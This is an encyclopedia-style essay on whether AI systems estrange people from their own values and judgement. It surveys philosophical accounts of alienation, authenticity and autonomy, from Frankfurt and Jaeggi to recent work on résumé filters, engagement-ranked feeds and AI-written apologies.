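# Alienation from one's own values and judgement in a world shaped by advanced AI

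## What it means to be alienated from one's own values

People are alienated from their own values and judgement when they are estranged from what they care about, or from their own way of working out what to do. Philosophers have written about alienation since the eighteenth century, mostly in connection with work, religion and the state. A newer concern is that artificial intelligence (AI) may alienate people from their values and reasoning, as software recommends, advises, writes, predicts and acts for them in a growing part of their lives.

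Researchers take the claim seriously but disagree about it. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, sorts the risks those papers raise into four groups: agency and autonomy, identity and authorship, the capacity for relationships, and the making of meaning. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) examines autobiographies that people produce with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. It disputes what it regards as the prevailing assumption that algorithms necessarily displace a person's own reflection and self-discovery. Researchers need to define alienation before they can settle this dispute.

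### A subject, an object and a separation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alienation* defines alienation as "the problematic separation of a subject and object that belong together". The subject is a self, usually one person but sometimes a group, as citizens can be alienated from their government. The object may be an institution, the natural world, another person, or the subject itself. Alienation from one's own values is of this last, reflexive kind.

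The rest of the definition excludes cases where there is no separation or where the separation is not a problem. A woman who has no identity outside her family may have an unhealthy relationship with it, but she is not alienated from it, because she is not separated from it enough. An architect who takes no interest in the constitutional ties between Niue and New Zealand is separated from that subject, but there is nothing wrong with that. If the same architect stops caring about buildings after devoting her life to them, something has gone wrong, because her connection to her vocation ought to hold.

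Anyone who calls a separation alienation must explain why the separated things belong together. Theorists have traditionally appealed to human nature, but the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi asks whether people have actively made their desires and roles their own. The question applies even to values, which seem to belong to a person if anything does, because people pick up values from parents, colleagues and advertisements, and it takes some theory to say which of these have become their own.

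Gilabert (2020), in *Alienation, Freedom, and Dignity*, would remove the word "problematic" from the encyclopedia's definition. He defines alienation as a disunity between a subject and an object in certain circumstances, and treats the claim that the disunity deserves criticism as a further one. He thinks that combining the two blurs the line between describing and judging. Critics of AI nearly always use "alienation" as a complaint, so the encyclopedia's wording is closer to their usage, but Gilabert's warning still applies to them. If people's stated priorities drifted after a year of using an AI assistant, someone would still have to argue that the change was bad.

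Alienation can be problematic without being bad overall. A person who becomes separated from the community that raised them loses an attachment, but may gain an individuality that is worth more.

### Alienated and content

Subjective alienation is the experience of one's life, work or wishes as foreign. Objective alienation is a real separation, whether or not the person feels it. A person can have both, neither, or only one, and the cases with only one matter a good deal for AI.

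A person can feel estranged even when there is no separation beyond the feeling itself. For example, she might read a letter she wrote with an AI assistant's help and think it sounds like someone else's, although it says exactly what she meant. Her feeling should not be dismissed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a person who genuinely feels alienated really is subjectively alienated. Gilabert goes further and counts the feeling itself as a small objective disunity, because a person's psychological life is part of what they are.

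The opposite case is a person who is alienated and content. The encyclopedia imagines Julieta, whose way of life keeps her from developing her essential human abilities, but who enjoys it and rejects the ideal of self-realisation as too demanding. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), Herbert Marcuse argued that whole societies were like this, and that people took satisfaction in circumstances that estranged them. In *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, Karlan gives an example involving software. A hiring manager who cares about fairness uses a program to cut 250 applications to 15, interviews six people and hires a good one. Such programs can reproduce or worsen the biases of human recruiters, so she may well have broken her own commitment to a fair search without knowing it.

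If a person can be both contented and alienated, then users' satisfaction with an AI system does not prove that they are free of alienation. A drawback of this concept is that someone else has to judge whether a contented person is alienated. Gilabert lists this among the standard objections to talk of alienation, because such talk may encourage people to impose a way of life on others who never asked for help.

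### Values and preferences, authenticity and autonomy

A value is a lasting concern that guides many choices. A preference is a ranking of particular options at a particular time. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. They describe values as deeper principles that hold across situations, while preferences may apply in only one. A nurse may prefer night shifts this month because they pay more, and day shifts in the spring, while her concern for her patients stays the same. Changed preferences are therefore weak evidence of changed values, and so is conduct, because people can hold a value and fail to act on it.

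Authenticity means living and deciding by one's own values. Karlan takes his version from the philosopher David Brink, for whom an authentic decision follows the ideals that a person sincerely accepts, on reflection, when they act. Authenticity is hardly at issue when someone picks chocolate over vanilla ice cream, since most people have no commitments about ice cream. But suppose that a philosopher loves teaching, dislikes what corporate lawyers do for the rich, and applies to law school for the money and prestige. He chooses freely and can reason well, but his decision is inauthentic because it goes against what he believes in.

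For Karlan, this shows that authenticity differs from autonomy, by which he means free choice that expresses a person's rational agency. A person can also act authentically without autonomy, when someone compels them to do what their values would have recommended anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authenticity* (2014) similarly reports that a person can live by their own reasons, free of outside pressure, without expressing who they are. According to the ethic of authenticity, some commitments are so central to a person's identity that overriding them, even after careful reflection, would break up the self doing the reflecting.

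Other philosophers use "autonomy" in a broader sense that includes authenticity. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) treat it as self-government that requires both competence and authenticity. Competence is the set of abilities behind practical reasoning, such as memory, planning and self-control. Authenticity requires that a person's motives and values be truly their own, free from distortion or illegitimate influence. This broader sense suits the subject of AI better, because a system might weaken someone's ability to reason without affecting their values, or the reverse. It also takes into account how a person came to hold their values, which Karlan's examples leave aside. A decision can fit a person's values even if those values result from distortion or illegitimate influence.

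### What a person can be estranged from

A person may become estranged from their values, their reasoning, or their actions, and estrangement from one does not necessarily lead to estrangement from the others.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate much of this with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. Talking with an AI assistant might lead this person to believe that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. Or they might have the facts right but give in, without noticing, to pressure to accept that economic needs come before the environment. Or they might understand the facts and care about the forest but run short of time and ask an AI to draft their public comment, which then misstates their position. Sharma and colleagues count these as separate failures of belief, value judgement and action, and call a person who experiences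 any of them "situationally disempowered".

Their measure concerns outcomes, as they say, and leaves out people's capacities. Suppose someone hands the whole forest question to an assistant and ends up with true beliefs, a verdict that matches their values and a comment that expresses it. By this measure, nothing has gone wrong. But if judgement means working out for oneself what is true, what matters and what to do, the person has not exercised it. *AI as IA* (2025), which examines AI as a means of enhancing human thought, discusses the fear that people who regularly leave their moral and practical reasoning to an AI adviser will lose the ability to do it through lack of practice. It also considers a reply from the extended mind thesis, which holds that outside objects can, under the right conditions, become part of a person's mind. If an adviser can be part of its user's mind, its reasoning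 may be the user's own, and this kind of alienation would be rarer than it looks.

### Five roles for AI

AI systems enter people's choices at different points. Five roles cover most of everyday use:

- Recommending: a video app selects the clip that a viewer sees next. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, describes how a typical recommender system filters perhaps millions of items down to about 500, then ranks those by how engaging it predicts each will be for that user.
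- Advising: someone describes a quarrel with a partner and asks an assistant who is in the wrong. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which the assistant pronounced an absent person "toxic" or "narcissistic" and prescribed what to do about the relationship.
- Drafting: someone asks for a message to send to a date and sends it as it stands. In one pattern that Sharma and colleagues describe, this went on for 50 to 100 exchanges or more in a single conversation, down to the emojis and the hour of sending.
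- Predicting: a phone offers a reply to a message before its owner has thought of one. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, look ahead to a system that works out which dish a diner would like best at an unfamiliar restaurant.
- Acting: an assistant books the table itself.

One assistant may recommend, advise, draft, predict and act for someone in the same afternoon. These roles differ in how much of the choice they leave to the person. A recommendation shapes which options someone sees but leaves them to choose. Advice comes while they deliberate, and a draft supplies the words once they have decided roughly what they want to say. A prediction can come before they start deliberating, and if the system also acts on it, they may have no choice left to make. Schiller and colleagues use the word "intercept" for a system pre-empting a person's initiative in this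 way.

### Lena's decision

In an invented case, Lena is a nurse who has worked on the same hospital ward for years and cares about her patients. She has an offer of a better-paid job elsewhere and asks an AI assistant whether to leave. The case has three variants.

In variant A, the assistant's answers emphasise salary, pension and the cost of housing, and barely mention the patients. Lena takes the new post. She still cares about her patients as much as she did before, but she has acted against that concern.

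In variant B, the assistant uses a long record of Lena's messages and past decisions to predict what she would choose. The prediction is correct, in that she would have reached the same answer after a week of hard thought. Lena reads the answer and complies without doing that thinking.

In variant C, the assistant combines Lena's ratings for pay, hours, travel and time with patients into one score out of 100 for each job. Lena finds the score helpful. Then she starts to check it for its own sake, and after some months a higher score has become what she wants from her working life.

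Variant A is the easiest to describe, because Lena is estranged from what she does. Her decision fails Karlan's test of authenticity whether she lies awake over it or enjoys the salary and never thinks of the ward again. In variant B her decision fits her values, so if she has lost anything, it is her own part in reaching that decision. Variant C is harder because once Lena cares about the score, and would say so on reflection, she acts on something she sincerely accepts. Her decisions then pass a test that compares them with her present values. The definition of alienation does not settle whether the score is alien to her or she has simply changed.

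Five views bear on cases like these. The first is that AI leads people to act against values they endorse. It draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, on whom Brown also builds, and his idea that people who fail to follow the desires they stand behind are estranged from themselves. The second is that values one has not worked out are not one's own. In Jaeggi's spirit, people have to make a value theirs by their own activity, so even a correct answer can leave them alienated if they merely take it over. The third is that institutions and culture run by AI replace people's values. This view draws on Marx and attributes the separation to how a society arranges its work, markets and culture, however careful each user may be. The fourth is that AI can bring people closer to their own values, because good recommendations, advice and questions can help them find out what they care about and act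 on it. The fifth is that tools have always remade people's values. On this view, AI continues a history at least as old as writing, which a king in Plato's *Phaedrus* already distrusted, and a value is not alien merely because a tool helped to form it.

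## The view that AI leads people to act against values they endorse

People can do what they want and still wish they wanted something else. On this view, AI widens the gap between the desires people act on and the desires they wish they had. Everyday software feeds desires that people would rather not act on, or steers them into choices that conflict with what they care about, and either way they become estranged from what they do.

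### Desires about desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) distinguished two levels of desire. First-order desires are for things such as a cigarette or another hour of videos, while second-order desires are about other desires, as when a smoker wants to stop wanting cigarettes. *What is Peculiarly Characteristic of Humans* illustrates the difference with a dog that wants a biscuit but doesn't want to come indoors to get it. The dog has conflicting desires, but on Frankfurt's view it cannot want to be rid of one of them.

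Sometimes a person also wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt called this a second-order volition, and he thought that only a creature with such volitions was a person. He called a creature without them a "wanton". Peeters explains in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that a wanton does not care which of its desires it acts on. In Frankfurt's example, two addicts crave a drug, but the wanton addict has no opinion about his craving. The unwilling addict wants to be moved by his desire to abstain, and when he takes the drug anyway, he can say that the force that moved him was not his own.

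The addict can say this because he has identified with one of his desires by siding with it against the other. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon quotes a later essay in which Frankfurt compares the mind to the body. Some movements of a person's body merely happen to them, so we don't attribute those movements to the person, and Frankfurt thought the same was true of some events in the mind. The addict's craving is in his head, but he is passive towards it, so Frankfurt called such a person "estranged from himself", a phrase that Brown takes up.

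*Frankfurt's Theory* distinguishes freedom of action, which is being able to do what one wants without restraint or coercion, from freedom of the will, which is being able to want what one wants to want. An unwilling addict whom nobody forces to act has the first freedom but lacks the second. The same is true of someone who watches one more video at midnight while wishing they didn't want to.

A second-order desire is not quite the same as a value, since someone might want to want less coffee just to win a bet. Frankfurt later gave more weight to what a person cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) groups his accounts with several others, including Gary Watson's, which replaces second-order desires with a person's judgements about what is worth doing. It calls these accounts "coherentist" because they all treat an action as a person's own if its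 motive fits that person's point of view.

### Decisions made with an algorithm's help

Karlan applies a similar idea to decisions people make with software. He borrows Brink's definition of authenticity, which requires acting on the ideals one holds at the time. Prudence, in Brink's sense, also gives weight to the ideals one will hold later. A student who gives away an inheritance because she thinks wealth corrupts acts authentically, even if she will probably disagree with the decision at fifty.

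The hiring manager with the résumé filter, whom Karlan calls Hallie, got a good employee but probably not the fair search she was committed to. Karlan varies her case to find out what the software contributes. In one version, Hallie has doubts and tries to find out how the filter works, but she can't question the program, and the company that sells it says its workings are a business secret. She uses it anyway because she is short of time. In another version, a human assistant sorts the applications. Hallie notices that the chosen applicants tend to have white-sounding names and degrees from elite private colleges, and asks why. The assistant wants "the right kind of people", and Hallie, appalled, throws out the list. The assistant may be as biased as the filter, but Hallie could discover the assistant's bias by asking.

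In the last version of the example, Hallie doesn't care about fairness and is happy with the assistant's list. Her decision is authentic, but Karlan sees nothing of value in it. He claims only that people who have commitments reasonably want to act on them, not that authenticity makes a decision good.

Unlike Frankfurt's addict, Hallie endorses every motive she acts on, but what her tool does conflicts with her commitment. Karlan therefore needs the further premise that facts a person could not have known can make their decision inauthentic. He defends it with the case of Dahlia, a doctor with an unconscious patient whose family she cannot reach. Dahlia consults a hypothetical program that predicts patients' wishes from their medical and demographic details, and on its advice she performs an invasive procedure. The patient wakes and says that she would have refused. Karlan thinks that Dahlia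 is blameless but that it is rational for her to regret how far her action departed from her commitment to respecting her patients.

The regret is plausible, but it may not support Karlan's conclusion. Dahlia could regret the outcome for her patient's sake. She also did act on her ideals, in the ordinary sense of the words in Brink's definition, but failed to achieve what they called for. A man who follows a wrong road sign and misses his friend's wedding has reason to be upset, but few people would say he was untrue to the friendship. Anyone who shares this intuition will describe Hallie and Dahlia as misinformed and reserve "inauthentic" for people who knowingly act against their values.

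The premise also raises a problem about ordinary searches. Karlan imagines Georgia, a graduate student who is choosing between philosophy and law school and wants to read a representative range of opinion first. In one version, some law schools secretly pay Google to promote articles that favour law, and she starts preparing for the entrance exam. In a second version, nobody pays, but Google happens to return the same articles. Karlan calls the first decision inauthentic but is reluctant to say the same of the second. But if authenticity is a match between commitments and conduct, Georgia's conduct falls equally short of her commitment to reading broadly in both versions.

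To explain when the danger is serious, Karlan lists four features of a decision that make inauthenticity likely:

- The algorithm gives a moderate amount of help. If it gives none, it can't lead anyone astray, and if it does everything, as in high-speed trading, there may be no human decision left to call inauthentic.
- The algorithm is opaque, either because even its engineers can't follow how it reaches an output or because its owner keeps it secret.
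- The problem is complex, so the person relies on the algorithm more heavily and any difference between its built-in priorities and theirs has more effect.
- The person knows little about such systems or about the social setting in which they work.

These features fit Hallie's case well. They fit Georgia's less well, because her two searches are equally complex, she understands both equally poorly, and the main difference is a hidden payment in the first. But the features are useful for spotting risky decisions, and they also apply beyond résumé filters. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to end a marriage has a complex problem, gets partial help from an opaque system, and usually has little idea how that system works.

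### Karlan's remedies

The simplest remedy is to abstain from using these systems. Georgia could talk to friends and family, instead of using a search engine, to decide how to live. Dahlia has no such alternative, and Karlan thinks abstaining is practically impossible at large employers because they already use filters so widely. He also doesn't think authenticity should always come first. If an algorithm stops a car from hitting a pedestrian, it hardly matters whether the driver's decision was authentic. People can also rely on a system less without giving it up, as when a doctor treats a program's diagnosis as a first hypothesis and then runs her own tests.

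Another remedy is to make the systems intelligible. Explainable AI typically uses a second model to explain what an opaque one did, while interpretable AI uses variables simple enough for a competent person to read directly. Karlan prefers interpretable AI where authenticity is at stake, because an explainer model adds its own uncertainty. But he concedes that interpretable models often perform much worse than the best opaque ones, and that companies keep many of their models private. His worry about explainers also applies to chatbots. Unlike Hallie's filter, a chatbot will explain its advice when asked, but a fluent explanation may not describe what produced the advice.

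The last remedy is what Karlan calls second-order knowledge, general knowledge about what algorithms are trained on and what effects they have. Without studying machine learning, Hallie can learn that résumé filters have done badly in fairness audits. This can make her cautious, but she can't tell from it whether the filter she uses is fair. Karlan recommends combining all three remedies.

They would help people who go against their values by mistake, but would do much less for someone like the unwilling addict, who already knows what he is doing and does it anyway.

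### Feeds that learn from behaviour

Social media feeds produce cases closer to the addict's. Brown calls the agreement between what people do and what they wholeheartedly endorse "volitional alignment". He imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and wishes she were a painter. Her desire to be a lawyer is strong enough to keep her in the job, but she doesn't endorse it. Brown thinks her endorsed desires make up who she really is even while she fails to follow them, so on his account even a regular bad habit is a way of not being oneself.

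He draws on the literature on manipulation and addiction to argue that feeds work against such desires. The evidence on manipulation includes a leaked Facebook strategy document about working out when young people felt "defeated" or "useless", which an advertiser could exploit. On addiction, a 2022 experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let participants set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. With no incentive to do so, 78 per cent set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. This is good evidence that many people use their phones more than they want to, but it doesn't show how much of the excess comes from algorithmic ranking rather than from having a phone within reach.

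Brown's main argument would apply even to a company that had no wish to manipulate or addict anyone. It depends on how a recommender works. He follows a description by Luke Thorburn, Priyanjana Bengani and Jonathan Stray, who divide the process into four stages:

1. Moderation: the system removes or flags items that break the platform's rules.
2. Candidate generation: it narrows the remaining items to a few hundred that might interest this user.
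3. Ranking: it gives each of these a score for how engaging the user is likely to find it.
4. Re-ranking: it adjusts the list as a whole, for example so that posts by one person don't fill the top.

A simplified version of the score looks like this:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Value} ={}& 1 \times \Pr(\text{like}) + 3 \times \Pr(\text{comment}) + 10 \times \Pr(\text{share}) + 4 \times (\text{expected dwell time}) \\
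& - 6 \times \Pr(\text{fake account}) - 7 \times \Pr(\text{low-quality news}) - 10 \times \Pr(\text{clickbait})
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\Pr(\text{like})$ is the predicted probability that the user will like the post, and dwell time is how long they are expected to stay on it. The three subtracted terms penalize unwanted kinds of content.

Suppose the system has to rank two posts for a user who wants to read fewer arguments and more essays. One is an angry thread and the other is an essay she would be glad to have read. The inputs below are invented, and all three penalties are zero.

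| Term | Weight | Angry thread | Essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.20 → 0.20 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.20 → 0.60 | 0.02 → 0.06 |
| Share | 10 | 0.05 → 0.50 | 0.02 → 0.20 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.5 → 2.00 | 0.3 → 1.20 |
| **Score** | | **3.20** | **1.66** |

The thread scores nearly twice as high as the essay, although she is twice as likely to like the essay. Of the signals counted here, a like is the closest to a considered judgement, but it has the smallest weight. More than half of the thread's lead comes from dwell time, which she may never have decided to spend. The penalties could reverse the order. If the system estimated a 16 per cent chance that the thread was clickbait, the thread's score would drop to 1.60. But that penalty would depend on the kind of post it was, and the score still wouldn't take into account her wish to read essays.

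The predictions come mostly from what she and similar users have done, and Brown argues that behaviour is a poor guide to what people endorse. He imagines skipping one video and watching another for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed the second video, or it may only have caught his eye. He may think such videos are a waste of time and want more like the one he skipped, or he may want something different from both. He may have been hate-watching, or have stopped scrolling because his spouse was talking to him. The system records the same twelve seconds in every case and is likely to show him more videos like the one he watched. Brown takes this point from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that observers cannot infer people's preferences from their choices. Someone who sees a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of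 having bought another pack.

Brown concludes from this that recommenders foster misalignment "by design". That conclusion requires slightly more than the premise that behaviour is uninformative. If clicks and watch time were only noise, a feed's errors would be random, and it would sometimes serve people's endorsed desires by luck. A feed would steadily work against those desires only if the signals favoured impulse over reflection. Brown supplies this premise by pointing out that watch time doesn't result from careful decisions, and the experiment with phone limits makes it plausible that people's impulses about screen use often conflict with what they would choose on reflection.

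This is a complaint about what the system measures, and companies can measure other things. Brown suggests surveys, a choice between ranking services, and recommenders that users can talk to. He also thinks recommendations can help people understand themselves. But Stray and colleagues found that many people don't use the controls they are given. Brown replies that they studied existing controls, such as a button to see fewer posts of some kind, and that the finding may not hold for more ambitious ones.

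### Letting AI write to a partner

A different argument concerns what people owe to those close to them. In *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, Battisti (2025) imagines that Jamie has quarrelled with their partner, Kia. Jamie pastes the messages into ChatGPT, reviews the replies it generates and sends them. The replies express what Jamie means better than Jamie could have, and the quarrel ends. Many people feel that Jamie has done something wrong, and Battisti tries to identify what it is.

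Battisti argues that Jamie's apology lacks "second-person authenticity", which the other person in the relationship assesses. To meet this standard, Jamie must perform the act, including the thinking and feeling that go into it, and the act must be consistent with the character Jamie has shown Kia over time. A chatbot supplied with all their old messages might imitate Jamie well enough to meet the second condition, but Jamie would still fail the first. Secrecy doesn't fully explain the problem, because Kia might still mind if Jamie had been open about using ChatGPT. Laziness doesn't explain it either, since we don't blame people who find it easy to apologise. Nor may Jamie lack commitment, since someone who is unsure of their words might turn to ChatGPT because the relationship matters to them.

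Partners have two kinds of obligation, which Battisti calls outcome-based and authenticity-based. A promise to mow the lawn is outcome-based, so if I'm bad at mowing I can pay a gardener, and my partner will probably be pleased. Comforting her after her sister's death is authenticity-based. Even if I'm bad at it, I can't send a psychologist in my place, however skilled. Battisti counts apologies as authenticity-based too.

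Battisti answers the obvious objection that people have always asked friends what to say by distinguishing between kinds of help. A friend or chatbot that asks questions until Jamie understands the quarrel does no harm. But a friend who dictates the reply raises the same problem as ChatGPT dictating it, and Battisti accepts that we may have been too relaxed about such friends. He thinks AI poses the more serious challenge because it is cheap, always available and unlikely to refuse.

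Battisti's argument doesn't by itself show that Jamie is alienated from Jamie's own values. He sets aside the question of whether people are true to themselves, partly because he doubts that anyone can identify a "true self". If Jamie believes that only the quality of an apology counts, then Jamie has acted on that belief and still wronged Kia. The argument supports the view discussed in this section when combined with Karlan's definition. Many people believe that they should apologise in their own words, and anyone who believes this but sends a generated apology in the heat of a row has gone against their own ideal.

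Some evidence suggests that recipients care whether replies are algorithmic. Battisti cites a 2023 study by Jess Hohenstein and colleagues in which algorithmic replies led conversation partners to see each other as closer and more cooperative. But people judged others more harshly if they suspected them of using such replies. The harsher judgement fits Battisti's account, though a dislike of being deceived would also explain it.

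### Implanted desires

All of this relies on the person's endorsed desires to show what has gone wrong, but those desires can come from the same source as the behaviour. Suppose the user who wanted essays spends another year with her feed. She still reads angry threads, but she now admires people who read them and thinks essays are for the complacent. Her first-order and second-order desires now agree, so on Frankfurt's account she was estranged from herself a year ago but no longer is. By influencing her more deeply, the feed appears to have undone the harm it first caused.

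Frankfurt's account leads to this result quite directly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, on strict coherentist views it makes no difference where a person's higher-order attitudes came from, or whether they are rational or well-informed. On such views, an addict who does not object to being addicted governs himself. The problem does not depend on AI, because if the lawyer's parents had shaped her attitudes more thoroughly, she would endorse her desire to practise law and so count as governing herself.

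A related puzzle is why second-order desires should represent the person at all. If they do so only because the person endorses them, that endorsement requires a third-order desire, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first replied that a person can stop the regress with a decisive commitment, and later that it is enough for them to be satisfied with their motives, meaning that they feel no "restlessness or resistance" towards them. The second reply ends the regress but makes the implanted case harder, because a sufficiently agreeable feed might leave its user with no restlessness.

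One reply is that nobody creates their values from nothing. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* points out that if autonomy required this, nobody would have it. Autonomy depends instead on being able to assess one's values critically. If the converted reader can still ask herself whether anger is doing her any good, and could change her mind, her new outlook may be as much hers as the old one.

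Other philosophers amend Frankfurt's theory. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts "structural" versions like his with "procedural" ones, associated with Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele. Christman and Mele stress the person's ability to reason about their motives and revise them, so an upbringing that destroyed this ability would leave the person under the control of whoever indoctrinated them. This lets a critic object to a feed that wears down its user's ability to question it. The critic then needs a test to distinguish this influence from ordinary persuasion and education, and Frankfurt's hierarchy does not provide one.

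The objection limits the view but doesn't refute it, because it applies only to people whose endorsements have already changed. It doesn't affect the complaint of people who object to their own behaviour now. For example, someone who sets a limit on her phone use and wants help keeping to it doesn't need to explain where that wish came from.

### Acting against one's values without AI

People smoked against their better judgement and took jobs to please their parents long before recommender systems existed. Recruiters were unfair too. Karlan mentions studies in which employers who received identical résumés under different names were more likely to call back applicants with white-sounding male names. The fair comparison for Hallie's filter is therefore Hallie herself, tired and facing 250 applications, and she might well have done no better. Karlan gives reasons to expect algorithms to make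 inauthentic decisions more likely, but he doesn't measure how often people make such decisions with and without algorithms.

A defender of the view can reply that it holds even if AI only makes an old weakness worse. Unlike a cigarette, a feed adjusts to each lapse and next time offers something closer to what the person gave in to. Opacity also removes one way of catching mistakes, since Hallie could question her assistant but not the filter.

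These differences are real, but they depend on how companies build and use the systems. A platform that can rank posts by dwell time could also give weight to what users say they want to see. An auditor can run thousands of test résumés through a filter, which would be hard with a human recruiter. The view is therefore more convincing as a criticism of particular designs, above all feeds ranked on impulsive behaviour, than as a claim about AI in general.

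Lena's decision in variant A fails Karlan's test, but Frankfurt's account is harder to apply to her. On his view, she is estranged from herself only if she wanted to act out of concern for her patients but acted for the salary instead.

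## The view that values one has not worked out are not one's own

Karlan's remedies for the hiring manager and her filter are meant to bring people's decisions back into line with their values, so he would have no objection to a system that did this perfectly. Other philosophers think a decision can match a person's values exactly and still be alien to her, because she took the answer from somewhere else instead of arriving at it. On their view, a value or decision becomes her own through something she must do herself, such as weighing the reasons or finding the words.

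### Jaeggi on making a life one's own

Rahel Jaeggi developed an account of this kind in *Alienation* (2014), first published in German in 2005. She defines alienation as a "relation of relationlessness", meaning that an alienated person does have a relation to the thing in question, but a deficient one. An employee who feels nothing for her job still turns up every day and answers for what she does there, but she can't treat the job as part of her own life.

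Older theories explained this deficiency by naming something that people had from the start and then lost. For Marx, it was a set of essential human powers that people express through their work. *Reconstructing alienation*, a review of Jaeggi's book, describes two problems she finds with such theories. Few philosophers still believe in a human essence of this kind. And when a theorist overrules contented people's view of their own lives, as Marcuse did, the theory seems immune to criticism, since nothing those people say could count against it.

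Jaeggi explains alienation in terms of appropriation rather than a human essence. To appropriate a desire, role or circumstance is to identify with it and work it into one's life, which usually changes both the person and the thing. Suppose a new teacher takes over a colleague's lesson plans. After two years she has cut half of them and rearranged the rest, and she has become a different sort of teacher in the process. She has made the plans her own, although she had no original bond with them to restore.

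Her test for whether someone has managed this comes from the philosopher Ernst Tugendhat, who wanted a way to say that a person's life was going badly without telling that person what to want. In his view, someone who wants something without identifying with that desire doesn't have herself "at her command". A critic who uses this test can find fault with how a person relates to her desires without judging their content. The test assumes only that people can make their lives their own, so it doesn't need a fixed human essence.

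This is close to Frankfurt's idea of endorsement, but Jaeggi thinks Frankfurt presupposes a coherent will that puts a person's motives in order. In her view people are often ambivalent, and the self is something they keep making. If she is right, even a complete record of what someone has cared about doesn't settle what they will make of it.

One of the four cases in her book concerns a young mathematician who lived in the city, ate fast food and devoted himself to his work. He and his girlfriend then married for tax reasons, she became pregnant, and they moved to a house in the suburbs. He chose all of this, but he feels as if an alien power were at work in his life. According to Jaeggi, he never faced these steps as "practical questions" about what to do and what kind of person to be, because his life seemed to be taking its own course. She thinks he needs to become aware of the alternatives,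 which he could presumably do without giving up the house.

Software could produce more lives like the mathematician's. An assistant that finds the house, fills in the mortgage forms and suggests a nursery removes the small obstacles that make people stop and ask whether they want to go on. But he came to live this way without such help, and an assistant could also ask him that question.

Jaeggi puts part of the blame on convention, which limits the alternatives people can think of. Martin Heidegger had already written about this in *Being and Time* (1927). His term *das Man*, usually translated as "the one" or "the they", comes from the pronoun in sentences such as "one doesn't do that". He thought that most of the time people enjoy what one enjoys and are shocked by what one finds shocking. Nobody in particular has decided these things, so nobody has to answer for them, and people find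 this a relief. The mathematician followed convention in this way when he married and moved to the suburbs. Heidegger thought nobody could live without shared norms, because people need them to make sense of the world. For him, living authentically meant taking up shared possibilities as one's own, which is close to what Jaeggi means by appropriation.

### Taylor and Crawford on finding the words

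The philosopher Charles Taylor has long argued that people find out what they value partly by putting it into words. Suppose a woman feels uneasy about a promotion and at first calls the feeling fear. Later she decides that it is closer to guilt, because a colleague deserved the post more. Her new description could be wrong, because it describes something she already felt. But it also changes the feeling, since she now has a reason to talk to her colleague. Taylor wrote of such cases, "Discovery and invention are two sides of the same coin". *AI as Self-Erasure* (Crawford, 2024) uses the passage to argue against AI writing.

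At a dinner, Crawford sat next to a man whose daughter had just got married. The man had given ChatGPT some facts about her life, and it had produced a pretty good toast, maybe better than he could have written, but he decided to write his own. Crawford thinks that if the man had read out the generated toast, he would in a sense have failed to show up for the wedding. A father who struggles to say what his daughter is like may come to see their relationship more fully, and he misses this if the toast is written for him. Crawford thinks people also come to understand their own lives by trying to describe them. He once took something he did at eighteen for courage and now describes it much more harshly, and he has learned what he stands for through such revisions.

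Crawford then draws on Heidegger, saying that when a chatbot writes the toast, something has "leaped in" for the father and relieved him of a human task. He identifies it with *das Man*, because a language model learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the most likely next word. That describes a model's initial training better than it describes a finished chatbot, which its developers train further and which the father would steer with his own facts. Crawford also conflates *das Man* with leaping in, which in *Being and Time* is something one person does for another by taking over a task. Heidegger contrasted leaping in with "leaping ahead", which means helping the other person see the task as theirs and take it on freely. A chatbot can do either, as in Battisti's contrast between asking Jamie questions and dictating the apology.

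Taylor's argument may not count against generated drafts in general. People often recognise their own feelings in a poem or hymn they couldn't have written. Someone who reads five drafts of a toast and rejects four because they misdescribe her daughter is also finding out what she thinks. She is more likely to lose something when a draft is nearly right and she accepts it as it is.

### Moran on making up one's mind

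Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) asks why people should know their own minds any differently from how they know other people's. *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (Moran, 2004) starts from two differences. People can usually tell what they believe or intend without observing themselves, and others usually take their word for it. This is puzzling because a report made without evidence would normally carry less weight.

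Moran distinguishes theoretical questions about one's mind from deliberative ones. A person answers a theoretical question, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", by discovering a state of mind she already has, and a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by making a decision. Questions about belief are usually deliberative too. If someone asks Nadia whether she believes it will rain, she looks at the sky rather than searching her recent behaviour for signs of the belief. Moran says that for her the question about her belief is "transparent" to the question about the weather, and he calls answering it this way "avowal".

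But the weather and Nadia's mind are separate subjects, so it is not obvious why she may answer the question of whether she believes it will rain by examining the weather. *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* (Moran, 2004) argues that she may, as long as her reasons determine what she believes. Once she has concluded that it will rain, she doesn't have to check whether she believes it. Someone else can recommend a conclusion to her or judge it reasonable, but when she draws it herself, it becomes her belief.

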